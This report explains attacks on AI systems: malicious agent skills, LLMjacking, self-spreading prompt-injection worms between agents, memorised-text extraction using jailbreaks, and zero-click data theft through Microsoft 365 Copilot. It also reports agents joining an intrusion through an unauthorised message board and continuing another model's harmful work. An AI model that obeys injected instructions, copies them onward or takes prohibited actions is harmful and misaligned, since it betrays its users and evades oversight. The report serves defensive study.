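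Nearly all of the malicious skills, 335, appeared to belong to one campaign. They looked useful, but their instructions called for a "prerequisite" that was malware. On Apple computers this was a known password stealer, according to The Hacker News (2026), and on Windows a program that recorded keystrokes. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) lists the targets as access keys for AI models, server login keys, saved browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

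Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February. By 5 February, another security team had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. It is unclear how long the skills had been available or how many people installed them, partly because the attackers had inflated the download counts. Publishing a skill required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old.

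A malicious skill doesn't need to exploit a flaw in the agent. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that an installed skill gains the agent's authority, including access to its files and logged-in accounts. A skill can also consist entirely of plain-language instructions, so a scanner may find no suspicious program to analyse.

Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary widely. Koi's figure comes to 12% of the registry, and *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites an estimate of roughly 20% from the technology company Cisco. The same paper reports a study of 98,380 skills from public registries, of which 157, or 0.16%, were found to be malicious. That study counted only skills whose harmful behaviour researchers had confirmed, and it covered more than ClawHub, where one campaign had uploaded skills in bulk. The higher figures probably describe ClawHub at its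 worst rather than agent add-ons in general.

OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a service that combines many malware scanners, check published skills every day. OpenClaw itself warned that this was "not a silver bullet" (*SoK*, 2026). Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, studied the registry in June, when it had 65,175 skills and three scanners. Of the skills that all three had checked, 38% were flagged by only one or two.

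To find out which scanners were right, two security specialists reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scan results. Each scanner had caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the specialists thought needed attention. A language model caught the most, and VirusTotal caught 25%. The specialists also flagged skills that were merely risky, for instance to privacy, so these percentages are not malware detection rates. The results also apply only to the 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to the scanned version.

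### Data files from outside

AI systems also take in outside files for training, testing and retrieval, and some data formats can carry code. Files from NumPy, Python's standard package for numerical data, normally hold plain numbers, but they can also contain pickled objects, which can run code if the receiving program allows pickle. Four of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found were NumPy files. A data-processing system that loaded such a file with pickle allowed would run the same code, even if it never used the file as a model.

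Some datasets come with a loading script, a program that prepares the data on the user's computer. Ali and Case describe an earlier study that examined code from model files and dataset scripts on Hugging Face and found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for code packages. It shows that outside files can carry malware, but it doesn't identify an infected data-processing system or how long any infection lasted.

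### What would have stopped these attacks?

Scanning works best as a first filter. It catches familiar malware quickly, and even a slow scanner such as ModelShield takes a median of 12 seconds per model. But a clean result is weak evidence of safety, particularly for a new file. Using safetensors avoids this problem for the weights, because loading them safely doesn't depend on detecting harmful code.

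Signing helps establish where a file came from. When a project publishes through an approved automated process, PyPI can store a signed record (an attestation) linking the package to the process that built it. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes how this worked in the Ultralytics attack. The attackers slipped the first two malicious versions into the project's own publishing process, so both had genuine attestations. They uploaded the later two directly with an old access key that nobody had revoked, and these had no attestations. An installer that required attestations would have rejected the later two versions but accepted the first two.

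The records were still useful for the earlier versions, because investigators could tell from them that the attack had come through the publishing process and not through a stolen key. The LiteLLM attackers seem to have bypassed the official process and uploaded the packages directly. Requiring a record might have stopped them, but LiteLLM adopted this method of publishing only afterwards. On ClawHub, signing alone would have achieved little, because twelve new accounts could have signed their own malicious skills, and users would have learned only that the skills came from those accounts.

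A software bill of materials lists every package in a product and its version. It can help a company find out whether an attack has affected it, but it can't prevent an attack like the one on LiteLLM, since the malicious versions would have been listed under a trusted name. Many companies that never chose LiteLLM may have received it as part of another package, such as an agent framework. LiteLLM's notice included user-contributed scripts that search old build logs for the two malicious versions. A company with an accurate list could have looked for those versions there instead, provided that the list covered developers' computers and automated builds as well as finished products.

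A lock file records the exact version of each package and a hash of its contents, and, unlike with an ordinary list, the installer refuses anything that doesn't match. This would have protected LiteLLM's users unless they updated the lock file during those few hours.

PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore packages published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM versions and, as far as their lifetimes are known, the Ultralytics versions too. But a cooldown delays urgent security fixes unless the company exempts them, and it works only if someone else finds the malware in the meantime. If everyone used one, the outside researchers PyPI relies on to scan new packages could still find some malware, but the LiteLLM malware was caught because it crashed a computer on which somebody had installed it.

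### Hijacked model servers

Attackers can also profit from a model server without installing anything on it. Large models are expensive to run, and some owners leave their servers open to anyone on the internet. An attacker who finds an open server can send it requests at the owner's expense. Security companies call this LLMjacking, a term that also covers using stolen access keys for commercial models.

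In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an AI agent that seeks out unprotected AI servers. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that researchers had set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitates an unprotected AI service. It received over 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. That summer the attackers mistook the decoy for a usable model and sent it the agent's full instructions, which it captured.

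The agent used hijacked models to plan its attacks. This also kept the attackers anonymous and avoided the bans that a commercial provider might impose. The agent's instructions covered about 74 tools, for tasks such as finding targets, stealing credentials and installing mining software, and allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The decoy never ran the tools, so Symantec learned what the agent was designed to do but not how often it succeeded. None of the individual techniques was new, but Symantec is concerned that an attacker with little skill could give such an agent a goal and leave it to work.

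Sysdig, another security company, saw a similar attack on 12 June 2026, in which an intruder used an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. F5 reports that in January the security companies SentinelOne and Censys counted 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models. How many of these have been hijacked is unknown. Business Standard (2026) describes a technique that the security company CrowdStrike calls cost harvesting, in which an attacker generates requests only to run up the victim's bill.

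The ordinary fix for an exposed server is to require a login and to keep the server off the public internet if outsiders don't need it. Spending limits and alerts help when an attacker has a valid key, because the login check won't stop their requests.

### Is an infected AI server different from any other?

The malware attack on LiteLLM was in most respects an ordinary software attack. The weakness that let the malware in would exist without any AI, so it is an ordinary software weakness by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's test. The malware stole the same kinds of credentials it would have stolen from a web server. LiteLLM gave affected users the standard advice to remove the bad version, look for signs of further intrusion and replace every password and key on the computer.

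AI systems differ from other systems in what an attacker finds there. A server that passes requests to several AI providers holds keys for all of them, and anyone who steals a key can charge their computing to its owner. An agent may be logged in to a person's mail, files and company systems, so malware that controls the agent can use those accounts without breaking into each one.

An attacker who can write to the server can also change the model's weights or system prompt. Removing the malware would not undo this, and a malware scan would not check for it. Schulz and colleagues checked whether a malicious model was involved in the Ultralytics attack and found no sign of one. But after an intrusion, a deployer still has to compare the weights and system prompt with copies stored where the attacker could not reach.

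## Can malicious instructions spread from one AI agent to another?

In laboratory tests, a single malicious message has spread along chains of AI agents without further help from the attacker. Researchers have not yet documented a self-sustaining outbreak of this kind among agents in public use.

Malicious instructions can spread between AI agents much like a computer worm, through a prompt injection that tells an agent to copy the injection into something it writes later. The injection usually also tells the agent to take some harmful action. The copy may end up in an email, a shared document or a group chat, where another agent reads it and follows the same instructions.

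Malicious instructions can spread from one AI agent to another only if three conditions hold. The first agent must take in text from people its owner has no reason to trust. That text must remain in the agent's memory, a settings file, a searchable mailbox or just the current conversation until the agent next writes something. The agent must also have an outgoing channel that other agents read.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, changed the permissions in one agent framework, which is ready-made software for building agents. Without permission to send messages, an agent stored the malicious instructions but could not pass them on. Without permission to write files, it could still pass them on, but they did not last. Removing both permissions stopped the spread but also prevented most of the agent's useful work.

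### Three demonstrations from 2024

The best-known early example is Morris II, named after the Morris worm of 1988. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, tested it on simulated email assistants that search a user's old mail for material when writing new messages. Each of 20 simulated users had 100 real emails from the energy company Enron, plus one containing the worm. The worm could spread only if the search retrieved it and the model then copied it. With 20 emails retrieved per request, both happened about one time in five when the assistant answered a message or expanded a draft.

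Once the search had found the worm, the model copied it with a success rate above 90% for about 11 steps from one user to the next. The rate fell to between 40% and 80% in later steps. The main barrier was therefore finding the worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* stresses that the study showed such a worm is feasible but did not observe one on public email systems.

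In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used an image instead of text. They simulated up to a million agents, all running the model LLaVA-1.5. The agents chatted in random pairs and showed each other pictures from their albums. The researchers put one specially altered image into one agent's album. After 27 to 31 rounds of chat, nearly all of the million agents had the image and were giving harmful answers.

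In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested small teams of agents that pass work down a line, for example from a document reader to an editor to a writer. Self-copying instructions could reach agents that never saw the original document. GPT-4o was better than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo at recognising the attack, but it was easier to infect overall because GPT-3.5 more often garbled the instructions or did nothing.

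Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that met in random pairs. The instructions reached every agent in a town of 50 in about 11 turns, but only when they also manipulated the software that rates each memory's importance. Without that manipulation, other memories displaced them and the infection died out after three turns.

### Tests on current agents

These early studies used simplified systems, but *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network. The three routes of infection were a web page, a direct message and a malicious skill of the kind attackers had already put on ClawHub. A trial counted as a success only if the agent stored the instructions in its settings, carried out the harmful action after a restart and then passed the instructions on.

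The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. It worked in 82% of the trials that used malicious skills, 55% of those that used direct messages and 51% of those that used web pages. Success also depended heavily on the model and on whether the attacking agent could retry after a failure.

| Model running the agent | Success on the first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% |
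| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% |

Zhang and colleagues then followed chains of up to five steps. Instructions that travelled as a skill got through 4.8 steps on average. Instructions that each agent had to write out again averaged 3.0 steps, because the wording became vaguer and less commanding with every retelling. In all 90 trials that tested restarting an infected agent, the instructions were still in the settings after five restarts.

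Malicious instructions can spread between agents that have no common chat channel. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates personal assistants with private memories, linked only by the reports and other files their users exchange. In the larger simulations, a single poisoned file led to the infection of 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, over as many as eight steps. In these tests, however, the assistants could send files to an outside service run by the attacker, which restored the instructions to their original wording. When that connection is blocked, the assistants have to copy the instructions from memory, and the copies degrade at each step.

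Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI's automated attack-testing system also found prompt injections that agents copied into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation and plans to train future models against such copying. The June 2026 paper *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* demonstrates a different threat, in which a language model directed a conventional worm as it spread between computers on a test network.

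### When does an outbreak grow?

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with the reproduction number, *R*, the average number of others that one infected individual infects while everyone else is still healthy. For agents it is roughly

*R* = contacts per day × chance of adoption × days infected

Suppose an infected agent sends messages to 5 other agents a day, each recipient has a 0.1 chance of adopting the instructions, and the owner cleans up the infected agent after 3 days. Then *R* = 5 × 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. On average, each generation is one and a half times as large as the one before, and the tenth has about 58 agents. If a defence halves the chance of adoption to 0.05, *R* falls to 0.75. Each generation is then smaller on average than the last, and the outbreak dies out after reaching an average of four agents, including the first.

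Above the threshold of *R* = 1, a large outbreak is possible but not certain. In the first example, the infected agent makes 15 contacts. If each contact has an independent 10% chance of passing on the infection, the agent infects no others 21% of the time. Including outbreaks that spread to other agents first, about 39% die out by chance.

Gu and colleagues derived the same threshold for their chatting agents. If *c* is the share of agents that carry the image, it changes at the rate

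d*c*/d*t* = *βc*(1 − *c*)/2 − *γc*

Here *β* is the chance that a carrier infects a clean partner, and *γ* is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round because newer pictures push it out of a full album. The division by 2 is there because only the agent asking the questions can pass on the image, and each agent asks in half of its chats. When few agents are infected, their share grows only if *β* is more than twice *γ*. In other words, *R* = ½ × *β* × 1/*γ* must be greater than 1, with time measured in rounds instead of days.

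Zhang and colleagues used their own success rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, each in contact with five others per interaction cycle. If owners cleaned up 5% of infected agents per cycle, at least 95% of all agents would eventually be infected, whichever of the five models the agents ran. If owners cleaned up half of the infected agents per cycle, 37–58% of all agents would still eventually be infected. With that same 50% cleanup rate but only one contact per cycle, an outbreak at the average success rate would die out.

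The projection is best read as a warning about what the design allows. It applies laboratory success rates to every contact, and those rates include up to three attempts of up to eight conversational turns each. Zhang and colleagues expect real outbreaks to be slower because real channels carry many other messages, people may notice odd requests, and some owners change the default settings.

### How agents differ from people in an epidemic

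The simple formula assumes that every agent is average and every infection is independent. But agents that run the same model have similar weaknesses, so an attack may work on nearly all of them or almost none. Unlike a vaccine, an update from the provider could also protect a whole group at once.

Contacts are also uneven, so an average contact rate would hide the few posts or agents responsible for most of the spread. One document in a shared folder may reach hundreds of agents, while most messages reach few. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, 59.6% of posts received no comment, according to *Form Without Function* (2026). Comments measure contact only indirectly, since an agent can read a post without answering it.

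Mixing different kinds of agent can also push an outbreak over the threshold. Suppose that each infected email agent infects an average of 0.5 other email agents and 0.6 coding agents, and that each infected coding agent infects 0.5 other coding agents and 0.6 email agents. Each group has an *R* of 0.5 alone, but together they have an *R* of 1.1, so a company that tested them separately would miss the danger.

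Unlike people, who often gain some immunity after an infection, a cleaned agent may be infected again if it rereads the same stored message. Agents also change the instructions as they paraphrase them, which usually makes the instructions less effective and slows their spread. However, this protection is not dependable. Zha and Wang used an automated search to find instructions that kept more of their effect after summarising and paraphrasing.

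### Defences that interrupt the spread

Each term in the formula suggests a defence. Developers can lower the chance of adoption by having agents treat messages from other agents as data, not as instructions. In Lee and Tiwari's tests, labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it reduced successful attacks by only 5%. Putting special marks around such messages stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded once the researchers adapted the attack. Using both methods together stopped every attack. These attacks were handwritten, and Lee and Tiwari warn that automatically generated ones might get past the combined defence.

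Written rules worked little better in AgentWorm. With four of the five models, telling OpenClaw to treat outside content as data lowered the attack success rate from 65% to 53%. Explicitly forbidding it to change its own settings files lowered the rate to 37%. If each successful attack leads to 5 × 0.37 further infections in a single cycle, *R* is about 1.85, still well above 1.

Controls outside the model were more effective, but only if they stopped the right step. OpenClaw can restrict which commands an agent may run and confine the agent's tools to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose files the system deletes when a session ends.

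| OpenClaw setting | Instructions stored | Harmful action carried out | Instructions passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With restricted commands, the agent did no visible harm but kept infecting other agents, and an attacker could later send out instructions that needed no forbidden command. The sandbox stopped the spread because the malicious instructions never reached the agent's permanent settings.

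Hardly anyone seems to use these controls. Zhang and colleagues examined OpenClaw settings files that users had published on the code-sharing site GitHub. None of the 14 active deployments or 36 backups had either control switched on, though 29 of the backups required a login. A login keeps strangers from operating the agent but doesn't stop it from reading a malicious message. Fifty public files are a small sample, and careful owners may be less likely to publish theirs, so the true rate of use is probably above zero.

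A defence can also check what an agent writes to memory and when the agent reads it back. In May 2026, Zha and Wang proposed a system called RTW-A, which tracks text from untrusted sources and has four parts:

- It locks the main settings files, so the agent cannot change them while running.
- It accepts new long-term memories only in a fixed format, not as free text.
- It refuses to load a file containing untrusted text while the agent has the power to take risky actions.
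- After the agent has read something from outside, it blocks risky actions such as sending messages or changing memory.

RTW-A stopped every attack the researchers had demonstrated. They also proved that no worm of this type can complete its cycle under RTW-A, provided that the system checks every relevant read and always tracks which text is untrusted. They applied RTW-A to only one of their three frameworks and did not report how much delay it adds or how many harmless actions it blocks by mistake.

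The last rule could be a serious obstacle. An email assistant's job is to read outside messages and answer them, and the rule forbids that sequence until a separate check clears the content. Zha and Wang report that normal work continued in their tests, but a company would need to try this with its own tasks before relying on it.

Limiting fan-out, the number of recipients an agent can reach in a given time, lowers the contact rate and gives people more time to notice the spread. Requiring approval for messages to many recipients would have a similar effect but cause some delay. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that four design changes to a six-agent system together cut successful injections from 31.2% to 4.2% across 14 types of attack.

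A filter can also look for copied text, since a worm has to reproduce much of its own text to spread. Cohen and colleagues built one that compares each email an assistant writes with the emails it has just read. It caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of normal emails. Instructions that are reworded as they spread would probably be harder for it to catch.

Clearing an agent's stored state shortens the time it stays infected. Because the AgentWorm instructions survived every restart, an owner would have to restore the settings and memory from a clean copy. The owner would also have to delete the infected messages from shared folders and channels, or the agent might pick them up again.

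### Evidence from real use

Moltbook should be a good place to look for malicious instructions spreading between agents, since its users are agents that read each other's posts. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,615,098 posts collected over 78 days. The researchers used a program that searched for 11 text patterns, and it flagged 9,247 posts, or 0.35%, as prompt injections. The flagged posts came from 1,746 of about 176,000 agents. The researchers did not measure the program's accuracy, and it may have flagged posts that only discussed such attacks and missed attacks with unusual wording.

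The share was higher in the first 72 hours. *Risk Assessment Report: Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, counted 506 injections among 19,802 posts in that time, or 2.6%. The number of injections per day changed less, from about 170 in those three days to an average of about 120 over the whole period. Both collections are incomplete and may have used different detection rules, so even that fall is uncertain. Still, an outbreak with an *R* well above 1 should have made the numbers rise steeply. These averages show no such rise, though they could hide a short burst.

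The posts also seem to have come more from people's instructions than from agents infecting one another. One actor was behind 61% of the attempts to make agents send commands to Moltbook's interface. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, researcher Michael Riegler says the most manipulative agents "were instructed to have this behaviour".

Counting injections may miss the more effective attacks. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) classed only 3.7% of the attacks they found on Moltbook as prompt injection, compared with 31.9% as social engineering, which relies on persuasion. The Decoder reports that the security company Zenity Labs, in an experiment, got over 1,000 agents to visit a harmless link within a week by posting on Moltbook. Posts that told a story worked, while crude injections did not. The experiment shows that real agents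 act on strangers' posts, but Zenity did not ask them to pass anything on.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found 15,387 injections on 11,722 web pages, based on only 363 templates. This repetition does not establish that the injections copied themselves, because people also copy text from one site to another. To establish an outbreak, investigators would need records of an agent reading the instructions, adopting them and passing them to another agent that did the same, over several generations.

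The closest known case in real use involved no outside attacker. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) summarises reports that OpenAI agents shared information on an unauthorised message board during an intrusion into Hugging Face. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated and counted roughly 1,200 participants on the board and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. It is unclear whether the idea spread from agent to agent, because many of them may have found the board independently or started from the same information.

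Wu and colleagues tested one part of that explanation. On normal tasks, agents carried out a prohibited action in 0–5% of cases. When the researchers gave them another model's half-finished harmful work to continue, the rate rose to 40–95%, higher than when the agents received the same harmful request directly. An agent that almost never starts harmful work may therefore still be likely to continue it. The experiment stopped at the first recipient, so it measured how often agents adopt harmful work but not *R*.

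## How can outsiders get at the data an AI system holds?

Even a malicious message that doesn't spread may cause an assistant with access to private files to send some of them to a stranger. Outsiders can also get a model to repeat text from its training data, or find a database that its owner forgot to secure. Which method works depends on where the data are stored.

| Where the data sit | Who can reach them | Can anyone delete them? |
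|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone who can query the model, if it will repeat the text | Not reliably, short of retraining without the text |
| Conversation logs | Authorised staff, and anyone who breaks into the log store | Yes, unless a legal hold or a backup keeps them |
| Long-term memory | The user, administrators and the assistant in later chats | Yes, but deleting the original chat may not be enough |
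| Retrieval index | Users with permission to open the source file | Yes, if the owner removes both the file and its indexed copy |
| Connected accounts | The assistant, with the user's own authority | Yes, but copies may remain in logs, memory or other apps |

Data is hardest to delete from a model's weights because no single group of numbers holds a given sentence. A provider can filter the model's output, but the text stays in the weights, and nobody can recall downloaded copies of a public model.

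### Why models repeat training text

Training adjusts a model to give a higher probability to each next token in its training text. This mostly teaches the model general patterns of language. But when the same passage appears many times, the adjustments add up until the model has memorised the passage and gives nearly every token in it a high probability.

The probability of producing a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

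*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*

If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, it produces the passage word for word about 61% of the time. At a probability of 0.5 per token, it does so about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. A long exact copy is therefore strong evidence of memorisation.

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could recover passages of training text from GPT-2, an early language model. Some passages contained people's names and contact details. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, including one verbatim passage of just over 4,000 characters.

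Later work recovered far more. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave the models only a short opening from each book and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Share of the book extracted | Jailbreak needed? | Cost of requesting the text |
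|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

These figures are not a ranking of the models by risk, because each comes from a single run with settings that the researchers chose separately for each model, partly to get past output filters. Most of their other attempts recovered no more than 10% of a book. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and recovered nothing.

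Ahmed and colleagues told the four providers about the method in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. It still worked on some of the systems when that period ended. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the percentages are partly out of date.

Famous novels are easy to extract from a model because many copies and excerpts circulate online. A private letter that appears once in the training data is much less likely to be extracted, so the results are more relevant to copyright than to privacy.

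### What counts as memorised?

Researchers disagree about how much a match with training text proves. Some count very short matches as extraction. Others, including Liu and colleagues and Morris and colleagues in 2025, argue that even exact matches are unreliable evidence, because models can also complete, word for word, real text that was not in their training data.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, think both positions lack a proper comparison with similar text the model cannot have seen. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from entries dated after it. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued the text exactly.

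The model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of passages from its training data and 1.84% of unseen passages, so predictable wording could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% is too high, because it came from one supposedly unseen passage that was actually in the training data.

The researchers also turned this comparison into a test for individual passages. The test scores a passage by the probability that the model would produce it, then counts how many of *N* unseen passages score at least as high:

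*p*-value = (1 + number of unseen passages scoring at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

If 4 of 5,000 unseen passages match or beat a candidate's score, the *p*-value is 5/5,001, or about 0.1%. A tester who accepts false alarms 1% of the time would call that candidate memorised. A high *p*-value does not settle whether the candidate was memorised, since a different prompt might still get the system to reproduce the text. The test also requires unseen text of the same kind, which may not exist for an old author or an unusual document.

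Cooper and colleagues reply that the sceptics' supposedly unseen texts included near-copies of training data. But they also found that a model can memorise text that nobody could realistically extract. They scored all of *The Da Vinci Code* on Llama 3.1 70B, using a recent novel by the same author for comparison. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of the book. An outsider with 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of it word for word.

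The gap arises because a probability can be far above chance and still tiny. If a passage has probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 10⁻²¹, the highest threshold in the book tests, a 95% chance of seeing the passage takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would last nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. Cooper and colleagues would call text "extractably memorised" only if it passes the comparison and someone could obtain it with a realistic number of attempts.

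Courts may care about both the text memorised in a model's weights and the text it outputs. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court found that either can infringe copyright. That ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues published in January 2026. Two US judgments had found that training can be fair use, but the plaintiffs in those cases had not shown substantial extraction.

For privacy, what an outsider can extract matters more. Standard tests use 50-token continuations, so they are a poor measure of whether someone could extract phone numbers or passwords, which are much shorter. But these short strings are hard to guess, so a comparison with made-up numbers in the same format could still distinguish memorisation from a lucky guess.

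### Theft through the assistant

An attacker who wants a company's current files is better off targeting the assistant, which can fetch them, than the model's weights, which normally don't contain them. Willison, a programmer who has followed many of these cases, describes the danger as a combination of private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, he counts about a dozen products with flaws of this type.

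EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider obtain private data by email. The attacker could send a worker an email containing hidden instructions, which had no effect until the worker asked Copilot a question and its search retrieved the email. The model might then follow the instructions and add the web address of an image to its answer, with private data written into the address. The worker's mail or chat program fetched the image automatically, which delivered the data to the attacker. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) stresses that the worker did not have to click on anything. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that required a click and that Microsoft fixed in July 2024.

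Copilot's permission checks did not stop the attack, because the worker was entitled to open every file involved. Aim Labs, the team that found the flaw, said in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. Aim Labs (2025) knew of no setting or user behaviour that could have prevented the attack.

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, a flaw with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers by the time it became public in June. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Aim Labs knew of no affected customers.

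The same team, now part of the security company Cato Networks, found three more such flaws the next year. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced them on 3 December. Each attack again began with an email that the victim did not have to open, but the data left by different routes. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one used images fetched through Microsoft's Bing search engine and another used documents that Copilot created. The third used Copilot's tool for running code, which was supposed to have no network access.

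Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the one in the code tool on 17 September and the other two in mid-November, more than eleven weeks after Cato reported them. Cato knows of no customers who were harmed, but its researchers complained that "too little progress has been made", and the dates support that complaint. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes CoSnitch, a chain of Copilot flaws that Microsoft fixed the same summer. Exploiting it involved planting false entries in the assistant's long-term memory.

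Assessors can disagree about how severe these flaws are. SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw made public in June 2026, let an attacker steal emails and security codes after one click. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026), the people who found it called it critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10 because the victim had to click. The US National Vulnerability Database judged that no user action was necessary and gave it 7.5.

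The statements that no customer was harmed are moderately good evidence, because Microsoft runs the servers and can search their records. However, outsiders cannot check its conclusion. In some of these attacks, one of Microsoft's own services would have fetched the address containing the data, so the theft could have looked like normal traffic.

### An unlocked database

On 31 January 2026, researchers from the security company Wiz found that a mistake at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, let anyone on the internet read and change its whole database. They discovered this within a few minutes of ordinary browsing.

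Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a database service. Websites built on Supabase contain a key that visitors can see, which is safe if the owner sets rules for which database rows each visitor may read. Moltbook had not set those rules. Its founder had said publicly that AI wrote all the site's code.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that Moltbook's database contained access keys for 1.5 million agents. Anyone with an agent's key could post and send messages as that agent. Far fewer people were affected, because only about 17,000 owners had registered the agents. The database also held 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which included working credentials for other services, such as OpenAI keys.

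The number of email addresses is less certain. Wiz's headline figure is 35,000, which Fortune (2026) and others repeated. But Wiz also lists over 17,000 owners and 29,631 people who had signed up for a future product. If every owner had an address on file and nobody was on both lists, the total would be more than 46,000. The sign-ups alone put the minimum near 30,000.

Moltbook's first repairs stopped outsiders from reading the most sensitive tables but not from editing posts. Until it closed this last gap, just over three hours after Wiz first made contact, an attacker could have put malicious instructions into posts that thousands of agents would read. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same open database, so others may have too. Wiz deleted its copy of the data and reported no sign of theft, but such exposures often leave little trace of who viewed the data.

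### Which route does the most harm?

The newest methods have the least documented harm. EchoLeak and ReLeak could have exposed almost anything a worker could open, but they have no known victims. Extraction from weights has produced whole novels, mostly in tests and lawsuits. Moltbook's mistake exposed real people's addresses and private messages, though nobody has shown that criminals took them.

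The clearest cases of actual theft came from ordinary malware, such as the compromised Ultralytics package. A deployer with limited time should probably start by securing the database and checking code packages.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer methods. Stolen passwords can be noticed when someone uses them, and scans can find open databases, but a theft through an assistant may never be discovered. Attackers also had little reason to develop such methods when few companies connected assistants to their files.

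### Protections for the data, and their costs

Removing duplicates from training data takes less work than any other protection against memorisation. Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages about ten times less often. Training also took fewer steps, so the main extra work is finding the duplicates. Near-copies are harder to find than exact copies, and deduplication does not protect a secret that appears only once.

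Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee for text that appears once. Suppose two training datasets, *D* and *D*′, differ in a single record. A randomised training method *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

In other words, adding or removing one record can hardly change the model that training produces. Epsilon (*ε*) limits the change, and a smaller value means more privacy. Delta (*δ*), often less than one in a billion, allows for cases that break the limit.

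Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that your record was in the training data. The table shows how confident the model could make him at different values of epsilon, ignoring *δ*.

| *ε* | exp(*ε*) | Attacker's highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

The guarantee also covers extraction. If a model trained without your record would output your ten-digit account number with a probability of 1 in 10 billion, then with *ε* = 2 the probability for a model trained on the record is at most 7.4 in 10 billion, plus *δ*. Real attacks usually succeed much less often than this worst-case limit allows, so an epsilon of 8 may protect the record better than its very loose limit suggests.

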